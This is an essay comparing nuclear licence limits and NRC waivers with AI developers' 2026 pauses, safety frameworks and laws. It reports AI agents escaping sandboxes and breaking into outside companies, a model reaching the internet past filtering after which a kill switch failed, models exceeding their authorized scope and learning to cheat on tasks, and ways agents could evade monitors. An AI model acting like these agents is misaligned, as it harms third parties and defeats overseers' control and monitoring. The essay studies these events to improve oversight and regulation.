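In mid-August Anthropic said in a 186-page report that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards the report described. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) presented this as a disagreement between Anthropic and OpenAI. On 31 August Anthropic announced that it had halted its outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) contrasted this announcement with the earlier statement. The two are compatible, because Anthropic had stopped some kinds of training but not the development of its best models. Still, the report was a poor guide to what the company would do within weeks, and perhaps to what it was already doing.

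Other developers had similar incidents. Meta reported in August that its Muse model had broken into another company during a test. After the Wall Street Journal asked, Google disclosed on 18 September that Gemini had broken into three companies in May. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions during its own cyber testing, 17 by Anthropic models and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

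OpenAI has been reviewing its agents' past activity since July. By late October it had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity. The incident with the agent on the Medicare portal came to light during this review, two months after it happened.

### A 30-minute deadline

On 18 August, OpenAI published a rule that is useful to compare with technical specifications. AI monitors now watch reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the monitors identify a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. The teams have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alert was false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

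Like a limiting condition for operation, the new rule has a condition, a required action and a deadline. It also rightly requires staff to justify continuing a test, whereas the staff on call on 27 June needed a reason to stop the test.

OpenAI hasn't explained why it chose 30 minutes, but the July attack offers some support for the choice. When OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through its new monitoring, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Even if responders had then used their full half hour, they would have stopped the agents more than a day before the breach.

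The margin is less comfortable than it looks. OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this attack, so the replay tested the system on a case its designers already knew. Later agents may also be faster. Once the July agents were running their own commands on a Hugging Face machine, they took less than 13 hours to gain administrator access to several groups of machines. A deadline based on one attack should therefore shorten as models improve.

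Unlike a nuclear one, the rule also doesn't set conditions for resuming work. In its technical report, OpenAI promised a protocol to clarify who can pause work, isolate systems and approve their restoration, so these powers were still partly undefined in August. "Expected to pause" is weaker than a licence condition because nobody outside the company can penalize a team that takes 45 minutes.

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. A company under pressure to save money might be tempted to monitor less, just as nuclear companies prefer longer test intervals.

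People are also slow compared with agents. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reported that in late September OpenAI proposed automatically pausing a run when it triggers a priority alert. The proposal was part of guidelines for the safety cases that OpenAI wants developers to prepare before continuing frontier training. An automatic pause would work like a reactor trip, which shuts down the reactor without operators first having to agree that the pressure is too high.

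### The September pause and what followed

On 20 September, under the new arrangements, a research model in training found a gap in the network's filtering and reached an outside chatbot. Monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. In the earlier case, agents first reached the internet in late May, and OpenAI did not shut that activity down until July.

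Stopping the model was harder than detecting its escape. The training run continued while staff investigated, and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the kill switch failed. A reactor operator would call this a failed safety system, and that is a reason to test shutdown equipment as regularly as alarms.

OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, a much broader step than it took in August. The pause ended after 11 days, when reinforcement learning and internal use resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The public learned this on 23 October from OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

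During the pause, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out of the rebuilt environment. They escaped from virtual machines, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found unintended ways to communicate. OpenAI says it fixed these flaws before resuming. It also says it found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors, a limited claim but more informative than saying the system is secure.

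OpenAI's agents in training now use a stored copy of web pages instead of the live internet. The company will keep this restriction until its safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* noted that OpenAI didn't describe what improvements would be enough. Under a nuclear plant's limiting condition, by contrast, operators know from the start what they have to repair.

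Outsiders have checked only part of this. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported flaws from a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents evade monitoring for hundreds of their actions, and a monitor that raises an alert in 15 minutes is reassuring only if agents can't avoid it. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

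OpenAI, by contrast, made its decision about GPT-6.1 Astra before the harm. It shelved the model's planned October release after the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). This resembles specification 3.0.4, which generally stops a plant from entering a new mode while required equipment is out of service. The framework supported the decision by making release depend on adequate safeguards, but it does not specify how often a model may overstep its scope.

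On 30 November Anthropic announced its own slowdown. It delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had caused the delay and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

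Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help build later ones. The limit is exact and, like the 72-hour limit for a diesel generator, rests on judgement. Amodei himself recommends 60 to 90 days, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026), which attributes the difference to competition and investors.

UNN also mentions a METR study, published in November, which found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Anthropic's threshold for AI research is a doubling of the pace of progress. If METR measured the same thing, the company was close to that threshold when it announced a delay that it described as voluntary. A framework that worked like technical specifications would make clear whether the delay was a required action.

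### What a safe state would be

Reactor operators who are unsure what to do can usually shut the reactor down. The fuel still needs cooling and shutting down has its own risks, but the licence defines each colder mode and lists the equipment required in it. AI developers can stop several different things, and stopping each one leaves a different danger.

| What the developer stops | What this prevents | What remains |
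|---|---|---|
| Training | New abilities, and bad habits that training would reinforce | The existing model, which staff can still run |
| Internal use and testing | Accidents inside the company | Weights that somebody could steal, and less chance to study the model |
| Tools and internet access | Actions on other computers, if the barrier holds | Harmful advice, and routes out that nobody has found |
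| Public access | Misuse by customers | Everything the model does inside the company |

None of these measures stops other developers. The attack on Hugging Face happened during tests of finished or nearly finished models, so a pause in training would not have prevented it. Withholding the research model from the public would not have helped either, because OpenAI never intended to release it. Only stopping the tests or isolating them properly would have prevented the attack.

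Isolation is difficult because an isolated model still needs support services. After July, OpenAI reduced the connections through which models might reach the internet but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. Its own agents later found flaws in almost every one of these services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI could not simply remove logging, because staff rely partly on it to know what a model is doing. A shut-down reactor similarly depends on its cooling pumps, but a flawed support service could also give the model a route to the internet.

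OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. If so, a developer that switched off all its models in an emergency would also lose some of its defenses. Nuclear technical specifications address a similar problem by suspending the requirement to shut down when a plant has lost all its auxiliary feedwater. An AI developer could limit the loss of defenses by running its monitors on an older model that it trusts more, or by using ordinary software where possible.

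The closest equivalent to cold shutdown in 2026 was OpenAI's handling of the research model. By 23 July staff reported that they had stopped all work using that family of models and locked down the weights. On 25 July OpenAI stopped training and running the model and others derived from it. On 29 July staff found another copy from the same family still in use and shut that down too. They moved the weights to restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys.

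The whole process took nine days from the discovery on 20 July, whereas a reactor under the catch-all rule has 37 hours to reach cold shutdown. The comparison is a little unfair, because OpenAI stopped the dangerous test on the first day and was improvising the rest. But the copy found on 29 July points to a difference that better planning will only partly remove. A reactor has one core in a known place, while copies of a model can be anywhere somebody has saved them. A safe state for AI would need an inventory of every copy, which developers would have to keep up to date before an accident.

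Deleting the weights would remove the risk of theft if the developer found every copy, but it would also destroy evidence. OpenAI and the outside investigators learned much of what they know from records of the agents' reasoning, but testing whether new training removes a bad behavior requires the model itself. Restricted storage is a reasonable compromise, though its safety depends on the company's security, which had just failed.

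Returning a model to use also needs defined stages. IT Brief New Zealand reported that, in an earlier case, OpenAI restored limited internal use of a long-running model that had tried to get into other employees' computing environments without good reason. OpenAI started with deliberately conservative controls, adjusted them later, and said it had seen no serious circumvention since the model's return. Starting with strict controls and relaxing them as evidence accumulates is sensible, but standards can slip unless someone writes down in advance how much evidence is enough.

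### Whether one company's pause lowers risk

The main argument against a company pausing alone is that its rivals would continue, and if a careless one took the lead, the most capable model might have worse safeguards. Amodei applies this argument to countries too, since he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. In his November essay he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but argued that companies should slow down enough to develop it safely. In February, Anthropic had dropped its earlier pledge to pause, for reasons related to competition.

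Sam Altman justified OpenAI's August pause by writing that the company had always said it would act if capabilities were outstripping safety. Sceptics doubted that a short pause was enough. Dan Shipper, who runs the media and software company Every, told Axios that researchers inside the labs had found the problem more widespread and longer-lasting than they first thought. Two weeks is probably too short to find out why models learn to cheat, though it is long enough to rebuild a network.

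These arguments are partly about different risks. If a company's own agents are breaking into other people's systems, stopping them lowers that risk whatever its rivals do, just as shutting down a faulty reactor helps its neighbours even if other power stations keep running. Most of the 2026 incidents were of this kind. One company's pause does much less to prevent somebody from eventually building a model able to cause a catastrophe, because another company can build it.

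The pauses were also short compared with the pace of progress. If METR's time horizon doubles every three and a half months, as the critic who proposed a two-month limit assumed, then 11 days is about a tenth of a doubling and six weeks is about two-fifths. A six-week lead would give a rival a real advantage, but it would decide who reaches a dangerous capability first only if the race were already very close. Longer pauses would be a harder choice. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends would be between three-fifths and six-sevenths of a doubling if they delayed development by that long.

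Investors seem to have tolerated short pauses. Anthropic paused some training in August and still raised $81 billion in November, in the largest public offering on record. By the end of that month its share price had fallen considerably from its early peak, so investors may be less tolerant of later delays, particularly if rivals keep releasing models.

A pause is useful only if the company uses the time. OpenAI spent its 11 days finding routes out of its own sandboxes, and Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems and moved technical staff to safety work. Amodei also wants government agencies, or organizations they license, to test models, and he wants risk assessments to cover models that companies use only internally. Covering internal models matters more for accidents like the one in July, because a law that applied only to released models would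 not have covered the research model that did most of the damage.

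## Who can change or waive a limit

OpenAI decided for itself when to pause its training in 2026 and when to resume. A nuclear company that is about to miss a deadline in its licence must shut the reactor down or get the limit changed or waived. The rules provide several ways to change or waive a limit, and the NRC makes the decision except in an immediate emergency.

### Changing a specification

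A company proposes its own technical specifications, but once the NRC approves them and makes them part of the licence, the company needs a licence amendment to change them.

Palo Verde, a three-reactor plant in Arizona, used the ordinary route in 2005. Its licence gave operators 72 hours to repair a diesel generator, and its owner asked to extend this to 10 days in *Proposed Changes to Technical Specifications 3.8.1, 3.8.3, and 3.4.9*. The NRC agreed almost a year later.

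For each amendment, the NRC must decide whether the change involves "significant hazards". A change does if it significantly increases the probability or consequences of an accident already analysed, makes a new kind of accident possible, or significantly reduces a margin of safety. People who live near the plant can request a hearing, but if the NRC finds no significant hazards, the Atomic Energy Act lets the amendment take effect while the request is still pending (NRC, 2017).

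Companies make many other changes to their plants and procedures without NRC approval. Section 50.59 of the regulations allows this if the specifications stay the same and the change passes eight tests. For example, the change must not cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident, create a new type of accident, or alter a design limit for one of the barriers. The company records its reasoning and periodically sends the NRC a summary. Fitting an equivalent pump motor might pass these tests, but fitting a part that slows a generator's start from 10 seconds to 11 would need an amendment, because the 10 seconds is in the specifications.

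Whether an increase is "minimal" is a matter of judgement, much like "significant" in an AI developer's threshold. The NRC's July 2026 proposal would let companies use calculated risk figures to show that an increase is minimal. This would make the test more exact, but the company would do the calculation.

### When there is no time for an ordinary amendment

A company can ask for an emergency amendment if its plant would otherwise have to shut down before the NRC could finish an ordinary review. The NRC may then skip the usual advance notice and comment period if it finds that the amendment poses no significant hazards. The company has to explain why it could not avoid the emergency, which discourages companies from creating one by applying late.

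A notice of enforcement discretion is narrower. The limit stays in force, but the NRC agrees not to enforce it for a short time. The notice is meant for unanticipated, temporary failures to meet a limiting condition or another licence condition, according to NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion*, part of its enforcement manual. If a repair needs six more hours and the deadline is two hours away, shutting down would disturb the reactor for little benefit, so the NRC might let the company finish. It can still penalize the company for any mistake that caused the problem.

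Neither route helps operators who have only minutes to act. In July 1982 the commissioners voted 5–0 to propose a rule for such cases (Chilk, 1982, *Staff Requirements*). The rule, now section 50.54(x), lets a company depart from its licence if the action is reasonable and immediately needed to protect the public, and if no equally protective action within the licence is immediately apparent. A licensed senior operator must approve the departure beforehand, and the company must report it to the NRC promptly. For example, if the specifications require a valve to stay shut but opening it is the only way to get water to the core, operators can open it and explain afterwards.

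Operators cannot use this clause to save money. A separate clause covers national security emergencies, which must be based on an act of Congress or a presidential order. The newer Part 53 contains a similar clause, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations.

### Sixty-two days at Palo Verde

Early on 15 December 2016, a connecting rod broke in one of the two diesel generators at Palo Verde's Unit 3 during a scheduled test. Nobody was hurt, and the reactor kept running. The licence gave the company 10 days to fix the generator, but the engine needed a new crankshaft, which would take longer.

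| Date | Event | Repair deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 15 December | Generator fails | 25 December |
| 21 December | Company asks for 21 days | |
| 23 December | NRC approves | 5 January |
| 30 December | Company asks for 62 days | |
| 4 January | NRC approves | 15 February |

The NRC decided the first request in two days and the second in five. The reactor ran for 57 days after the explosion, according to an Arizona Republic report summarized by the Society of Environmental Journalists (SEJ, 2017).

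The two approvals rested on different arguments. For the first, staff asked whether the plant had enough other sources of power and enough margin left, and considered the company's risk figures only as supporting information. Lewis (2016), in *Issuance of Emergency License Amendment to Palo Verde Nuclear Generating Station*, a note to the commissioners' assistants, lists what the company offered in return:

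- three portable diesel generators, in addition to two permanent backup generators that the plant already had for a total loss of AC power;
- a portable pump to supply the steam generators;
- no optional maintenance on the other emergency generator, the backup generators, or the lines and transformers connecting the unit to the grid.

For the second approval, staff relied on the calculated increase in risk. The NRC wrote in March 2017, when it rejected a petition against both extensions, that staff had concluded the increase met its guidelines "by a large margin".

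The earlier example with invented figures shows why the extra equipment mattered. In that example, a broken generator adds 8×10⁻⁵ a year to the core damage frequency, so 62 days would add about 1.4×10⁻⁵ to the probability of core damage. That is above the 10⁻⁵ that NRC guidance allows for a one-time extension, even with compensating measures. A broken generator would add much less risk at a plant with several other ways to power its pumps.

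The strongest objections came from inside the NRC. Troy Pruett, who oversaw the agency's inspectors at Palo Verde and other plants in the region, filed a formal dissent against each extension. His main concern was a large pipe break at the same time as a grid failure. The broken generator, had it been working, would have started automatically and powered its safety equipment within 40 seconds. Staff would have needed at least 20 minutes to connect the portable generators by hand, according to the dissent, quoted in *Nuclear Leaks* (Lochbaum, 2017). The portable generators would help if the grid failed and the coolant circuit stayed intact, but they would probably be too slow after a large break.

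The NRC replied that the other emergency generator still worked and that, under the 1980 letter on operability, the company did not have to assume that generator would also fail during an allowed outage time. Staff also judged that pipe breaks contributed little to the added risk, which is plausible. If a large pipe broke once in 100,000 reactor-years, the chance of a break during the 62 days would be about 1.7 in a million, and the grid and the other generator would also have to fail.

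But the 1980 letter sets no time limit, so it supports 62 days no better than 10 or 200. In its guidance on generators, the NRC told staff not to consider requests for more than 14 days. Replying to the petition, the agency argued that the approvals met the intent of the guidance and that the 14-day figure might need updating because plants had acquired portable equipment since Fukushima.

Critics also pointed to the D.C. Cook plant in Michigan. In 2015 its owner asked to run for up to 65 days with a broken generator. NRC staff said they would refuse, so the owner withdrew the request and shut the reactor down for about two months. In a letter to Lochbaum, the NRC (2017) explained that the owner had not found the cause of the failure, could not rule out the same fault in the other generator, and had not shown that its risk model was good enough. The NRC also admitted that staff had been mistaken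 to give as another reason that the plant could not cope with a pipe break, a grid failure and the loss of the remaining generator together.

The distinction is reasonable for the second Palo Verde extension but weaker for the first. On 23 December the company was still collecting and analysing data about the failure, so it was in much the same position as Cook's owner. The second approval required the reactor to shut down if the cause turned out to threaten the other generator. The first had no such condition, and the panel that reviewed Pruett's dissents found that NRC staff could not adequately explain why.

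Lochbaum (2017), in *NRC's Decision Making*, summarizes the panel's report. A majority supported the approvals, but the panel found that:

- the company's risk calculation assumed that no other safety equipment would be out for testing or maintenance during the extension, which was unrealistic;
- staff had not independently checked the company's risk figures for the first approval;
- staff had not strictly followed the 14-day guidance, and should have explained why;
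- there was no discernible difference between the Cook and Palo Verde requests.

Lochbaum could not see how the panel found so many faults and still endorsed the decision. One answer is that a decision can be acceptable even when its justification is poor. Later evidence was reassuring. NRC's *Palo Verde Nuclear Generating Station* (2017) records that NRC inspectors who arrived in February accepted that the most probable cause was a misalignment left by the same engine's breakdown in 1986. A fatigue crack had started in 2013 and was then too small for the company's ultrasonic equipment to detect. The other generators showed no sign of the fault. But staff did not have this explanation when they granted the first extension, so the outcome doesn't vindicate their reasoning.

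The public's formal route, a petition to the NRC, was too slow to affect the extension. The NRC received the petition on 23 January 2017 and declined to order an immediate shutdown. By the time it sent its full reply on 30 March, the extension had expired.

The dissents had more effect afterwards. In August 2017 the NRC began reviewing its guidance, including whether to set a maximum outage time even when risk calculations would support a longer one. It later allowed Palo Verde to calculate some of its own deadlines (Lingam, *Amendment to Renewed Facility Operating License*). Calculated deadlines cannot exceed 30 days, so a 62-day repair would still need the NRC's approval.

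### How Anthropic changed its policy

An AI developer can relax its own limits without applying to anyone for permission, as Anthropic did on 24 February 2026 when it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

In its original Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not stop developing a model it considered dangerous if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one, The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*.

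Anthropic's main reason for changing its policy was the danger of pausing while less careful rivals continue, which it calls a collective action problem. Under the old policy, Anthropic promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. The new policy separates what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do from what it plans to do alone.

Anthropic also replaced some promises with duties to publish. It now maintains a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals and regularly issues Risk Reports, which outsiders review. Holden Karnofsky, who joined the company after it made the original promises, argued for the change because he thought specific commitments had been a mistake.

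The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that people had relied on those commitments when making important decisions. He gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it broke the old rule, but thought it would make later promises harder to believe, including promises between laboratories and governments. In a second post, Mowshowitz described the new policy as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Anthropic can rewrite any part of it, so he thinks readers have to trust the company's judgement.

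Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes to two thresholds since the previous report, one for automated AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons. Some of the old thresholds were vague or hard to test, so changing them can be sensible. But a nuclear company would have had to justify such changes to the NRC before they took effect.

The new arrangement leaves a better record than an informal policy would. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) keeps the text of goals that the company has completed or significantly changed. One goal, from February, was to build an internal method of finding ways around its weapons filters that works as well as the outside participants in its bounty programme do. Anthropic reports that it met this goal on 6 October, nearly three months early. Outsiders can compare what the company promised with what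 it says it did, but they can't block a change to its goals.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's framework had contained a similar exception since April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. If it does, it has promised to confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI is rewriting the framework, and the clause may change.

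These conditions are stricter than they might appear, and the public announcement resembles a published licence amendment. But OpenAI would be judging a competitor's safeguards, probably without seeing most of them, and would have a commercial reason to find them inadequate.

Nuclear regulation does not let one plant run with a broken generator because its neighbour does. The AI companies' argument for relaxing a limit when a rival has crossed it is different, because attackers can already use a dangerous capability that the rival has released, whether or not OpenAI releases it too. The added risk from a second model with the same capability may be small.

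But every company can reason this way. Suppose five companies each run an equally risky model, and relaxing safeguards would double each model's risk. If one company relaxes them, the total risk rises by only a fifth, but if all five do, it doubles. NRC guidance on permanent changes to a plant takes the opposite approach. If the plant's total core damage frequency is already above about one in 10,000 a year, the company will normally find it harder to get an increase approved, because staff want the existing risk to come down first.

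### What the law makes binding

Since 2025 legislators have begun to attach legal consequences to these frameworks. The table compares some of the new rules with a reactor licence.

| | Who writes the limit | Who may change it | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| US reactor licence | The company drafts it and the NRC approves it | The NRC, by amendment | Shutdown, fines, changes to the licence |
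| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | The company, in a framework it gives to the EU's AI Office | The company, which must tell the AI Office | Orders to reduce the risk or withdraw the model; fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | The company, in a published framework | The company, which must publish its reasons within 30 days | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
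| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The company, in a published framework | The company, which must publish its reasons | Fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| White House accord | The companies | The companies | No legal penalty |

Signing the European code is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is law. Companies that sign can use the code to show that they meet their duties under the Act, and others must show this another way. The code asks developers to define levels of risk and to say in advance which they would accept. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's duties for general-purpose models. It can request information, test a model and, if necessary, have it restricted or withdrawn from the European market. This is the AI rule closest to the NRC's power to keep a reactor shut, but a reactor needs permission before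 it starts, while the Commission mostly acts once a model is on the market.

California's law, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. They must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The state attorney general can sue a company that breaks its own framework.

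The law is weak here because the company can revise the framework first. It must publish the revision and its reasons, but it doesn't need the state's approval. The law may even encourage companies to promise less, since it penalizes them for breaking a specific promise but not for making a vague one, and any lawyer advising a developer would now notice that incentive. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause, though it gave competition as the reason.

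The fines are also small. A penalty of $1 million is about a thousandth of one percent of the $81 billion that Anthropic raised in November. A European fine could be far larger, up to $1.2 billion for a company with annual revenue of $40 billion.

New York's law broadly follows California's. The White House accord, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, covers internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by a committee of the board. An auditor might tell the public whether a company follows its own rules, which would be useful. But the companies can ignore the accord without breaking any law, and it does not prohibit any model capability.

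### Who should hold the pen

Drafting a limit and approving it are separate jobs. Nuclear companies draft their own specifications because they know their plants, and AI developers have an even stronger case for drafting their own limits. Their models change every few months, and much of the evidence about what they can do is inside the company. An official working from last year's tests could easily set a limit that blocks harmless work or misses the danger.

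Developers have a weaker case for approving changes alone. They gain from relaxing a limit and bear only part of the harm if something goes wrong. Palo Verde's owner also earned money on every extra day of operation, and the NRC granted its request. But the company had to make its case to a regulator that didn't share that revenue, and that regulator refused a request at Cook. The process also produced documents in which critics could find an unrealistic assumption.

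The Palo Verde approvals suggest that an AI regulator need not be too slow, since the NRC decided both requests within a week over the holidays. But the NRC's staff already had years of records on diesel generators, written guidance on outage times, and their own risk models. Even so, they didn't check all of the company's figures. A new AI agency without such resources might approve whatever it received, officially endorsing the developer's decision without properly reviewing it.

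Regulators also have interests and come under pressure. The NRC let Davis-Besse delay an inspection while acid was corroding its reactor's lid. The president has since ordered the agency to revise its regulations. A government that sees AI as a race with China could be more eager than the developer to relax a limit.

The companies' argument about competition still supports outside approval. If Anthropic can't keep a strict limit because its rivals won't, a rule that binds all of them would remove that reason for relaxing it. Anthropic's chief executive seems to accept part of this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he proposes principles for legislation and writes that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. A national law would not bind foreign developers, so it would solve the problem only among the companies it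 covers.

A workable compromise would let developers tighten their limits immediately but require outside approval to relax them. The regulator would have a fixed time to answer, with a faster procedure for emergencies. It would also have to specify what finding would end each temporary approval, to avoid the gap in Palo Verde's first extension. For example, a developer allowed to resume training before it knew why its agents had escaped would have to stop again if the cause turned out to affect its other models.

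## Setting AI limits without a validated model

The 2,200°F limit and the 72-hour limit took effect before anyone had a validated calculation to support them. AI developers and regulators could also write exact limits now, but they would have to base them on something other than a calculation of harm. The table compares four things a limit could restrict.

| What the limit restricts | Example | Exactness | Link to harm | Ways round it |
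|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing used in training | 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations | High, once the counting rules are settled | Weak | Better training methods; copying a larger model |
| The state of the safeguards | No frontier training run without an approved safety case | High for whether the tests and documents exist, lower for whether they are good enough | Through the protection, not the danger | Easy tests; sympathetic reviewers |
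| Estimated risk | Expected yearly damage below a set sum | The number is exact but may be wrong by a factor of ten | Direct, but unvalidated | Choice of scenarios and experts |
| Events | No unauthorized access to outside systems | High | Direct, but the harm has begun | Not looking |

### Counting the computing used in training

Developers can count the operations (additions and multiplications) used to train a model. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess the risks and reduce them, although it can argue that its model is an exception. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. The 10²⁶ figure comes from a 2023 executive order by President Biden, which President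 Trump revoked in 2025.

A developer can estimate the total number of operations before training starts. Training a language model that uses all its parameters on every token (a word or part of a word) takes about six operations per parameter per token. With 300 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, that comes to about 1.8×10²⁵ operations, above the European threshold but below the Californian one. An inspector could check the figure against the hardware. If 20,000 chips each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, they reach 10²⁵ operations in about six days and 10²⁶ in about 58.

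A compute threshold has an advantage over every capability test because it can apply before the model exists. Its weakness is its unproven link to harm. ONR's glovebox limit of four canisters is the largest number that analysis has shown to be safe, whereas nobody has shown that models trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations are safe. Legislators seem to have chosen round numbers near the size of the largest models of the time.

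The link between training compute and capability also weakens every year. Epoch AI estimates that better methods halve the compute needed for a given result every 4.5 to 14.3 months. A tenfold reduction takes about 3.3 halvings, or between 15 months and four years. A model that needed 10²⁶ operations when SB 53 took effect in January 2026 might therefore need only 10²⁵ sometime between spring 2027 and the end of 2029. A developer can also make a small model more capable without adding much to its training compute, by training it on a large model's output or letting it work longer on each problem after training.

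The AEC could make its cooling calculation pessimistic by assuming extra decay heat, which always makes the cladding hotter. More training compute usually makes an AI model more capable, but only if the training method stays the same. The European Commission can adjust for this by changing its compute threshold or designating a model below it, which makes the rule depend on judgement again.

Compute thresholds work better for deciding which models need closer attention, much as a reactor's mode determines which limits apply. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the categories in the European and Californian laws this way. The company applies its process for severe risks to its released models in those categories. The process covers internal use in only some cases, where the risk is that a model evades the company's oversight. The compute count is the same whether or not a model is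 released, so regulators could use it to cover both cases.

### Requiring safeguards to work

A regulator could also set limits on the protection without measuring the danger. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, like the ones British nuclear operators must produce.

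The most detailed account of the guidelines is by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The safety case would cover three kinds of protection:

- training that avoids teaching bad behaviour, which includes finding and repairing tasks that a model can cheat on;
- containment, with several layers of security, constant attempts to break out, and records of every agent's activity that nobody can alter;
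- monitoring that catches known kinds of misbehaviour, with the automatic pause for priority alerts that nobody acknowledges in time.

A colleague who had not helped write the case would then look for flaws in its argument, estimate the risk independently, and write a dissenting report, to which the training team would have to reply. Troy Pruett dissented at Palo Verde on his own initiative. OpenAI would require a dissent for every run. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would review the case, and any one of them could veto the run. The company would also have a plan for pausing every run that relied on the case if someone found a new flaw that undermined it.

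Parts of this are as exact as a technical specification. An inspector could check whether the dissent exists, whether the records are complete and whether the run paused on time. It would be harder to check whether the argument is good enough, and all the reviewers with a veto work for the company. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is difficult to predict.

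Control indicators could make the standard more exact. In risk management, a key risk indicator, such as a model's score on a hacking test, tracks a danger, and a key control indicator tracks how well a safeguard works. Campos and colleagues proposed in 2025 that AI developers pair the two, so that when a risk indicator reaches a set threshold, the matching control indicator must meet its own. For example, once a model can break into well-defended systems, the developer's monitor might have to catch at least 90% of staged break-ins.

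The statistics behind the boiling limit show how many staged break-ins this would take. If the monitor catches all of 29 staged break-ins, the developer can be 95% confident that it catches at least 90% of similar attempts, because a monitor that caught only 90% would have less than a 5% chance of catching all 29 (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). If the monitor misses one, the developer needs 46 in total to support the same claim. Showing with the same confidence that the monitor catches at least 99% takes 299 without a miss.

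These numbers are small enough that a company could repeat the tests every week. But the confidence applies only to attempts like the staged ones, and a capable agent might find a method the testers did not think of or recognize that an attempt is staged. Nuclear engineers, by contrast, could heat their rod bundles under reactor conditions.

The result also depends on how easy the model is to monitor. OpenAI gives the example of a model that states its intention to cheat while reasoning through a task. A monitor that reads the reasoning will catch it, but might miss a model that cheats without mentioning it. A developer could therefore pass with one model and fail with the next using the same monitor.

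OpenAI's later proposal for industry-wide thresholds has a similar gap. The company has not specified where the first threshold would be or what a developer would have to show to pass it, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary.

A control indicator doesn't measure how much risk remains. If agents attempt one serious break-in a year, a monitor that stops 90% of them lets through about one every ten years, but if they attempt one a day, it lets through about three a month. Somebody therefore also has to estimate how often agents attempt break-ins.

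### Estimating risk from expert judgement

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes several companies that have put numbers in their cybersecurity thresholds. Magic, an AI coding company, uses a tenfold cut in the cost of finding unknown software flaws or breaking critical infrastructure. Meta refers to flaws that would take human expert teams a month or more to find. OpenAI's 2023 draft framework suggested a doubling of hackers' productivity, but the company later dropped the figure, and the researchers could not find out why. These numbers are more exact than words like "meaningful" or "significant", but none of them gives the probability of harm.

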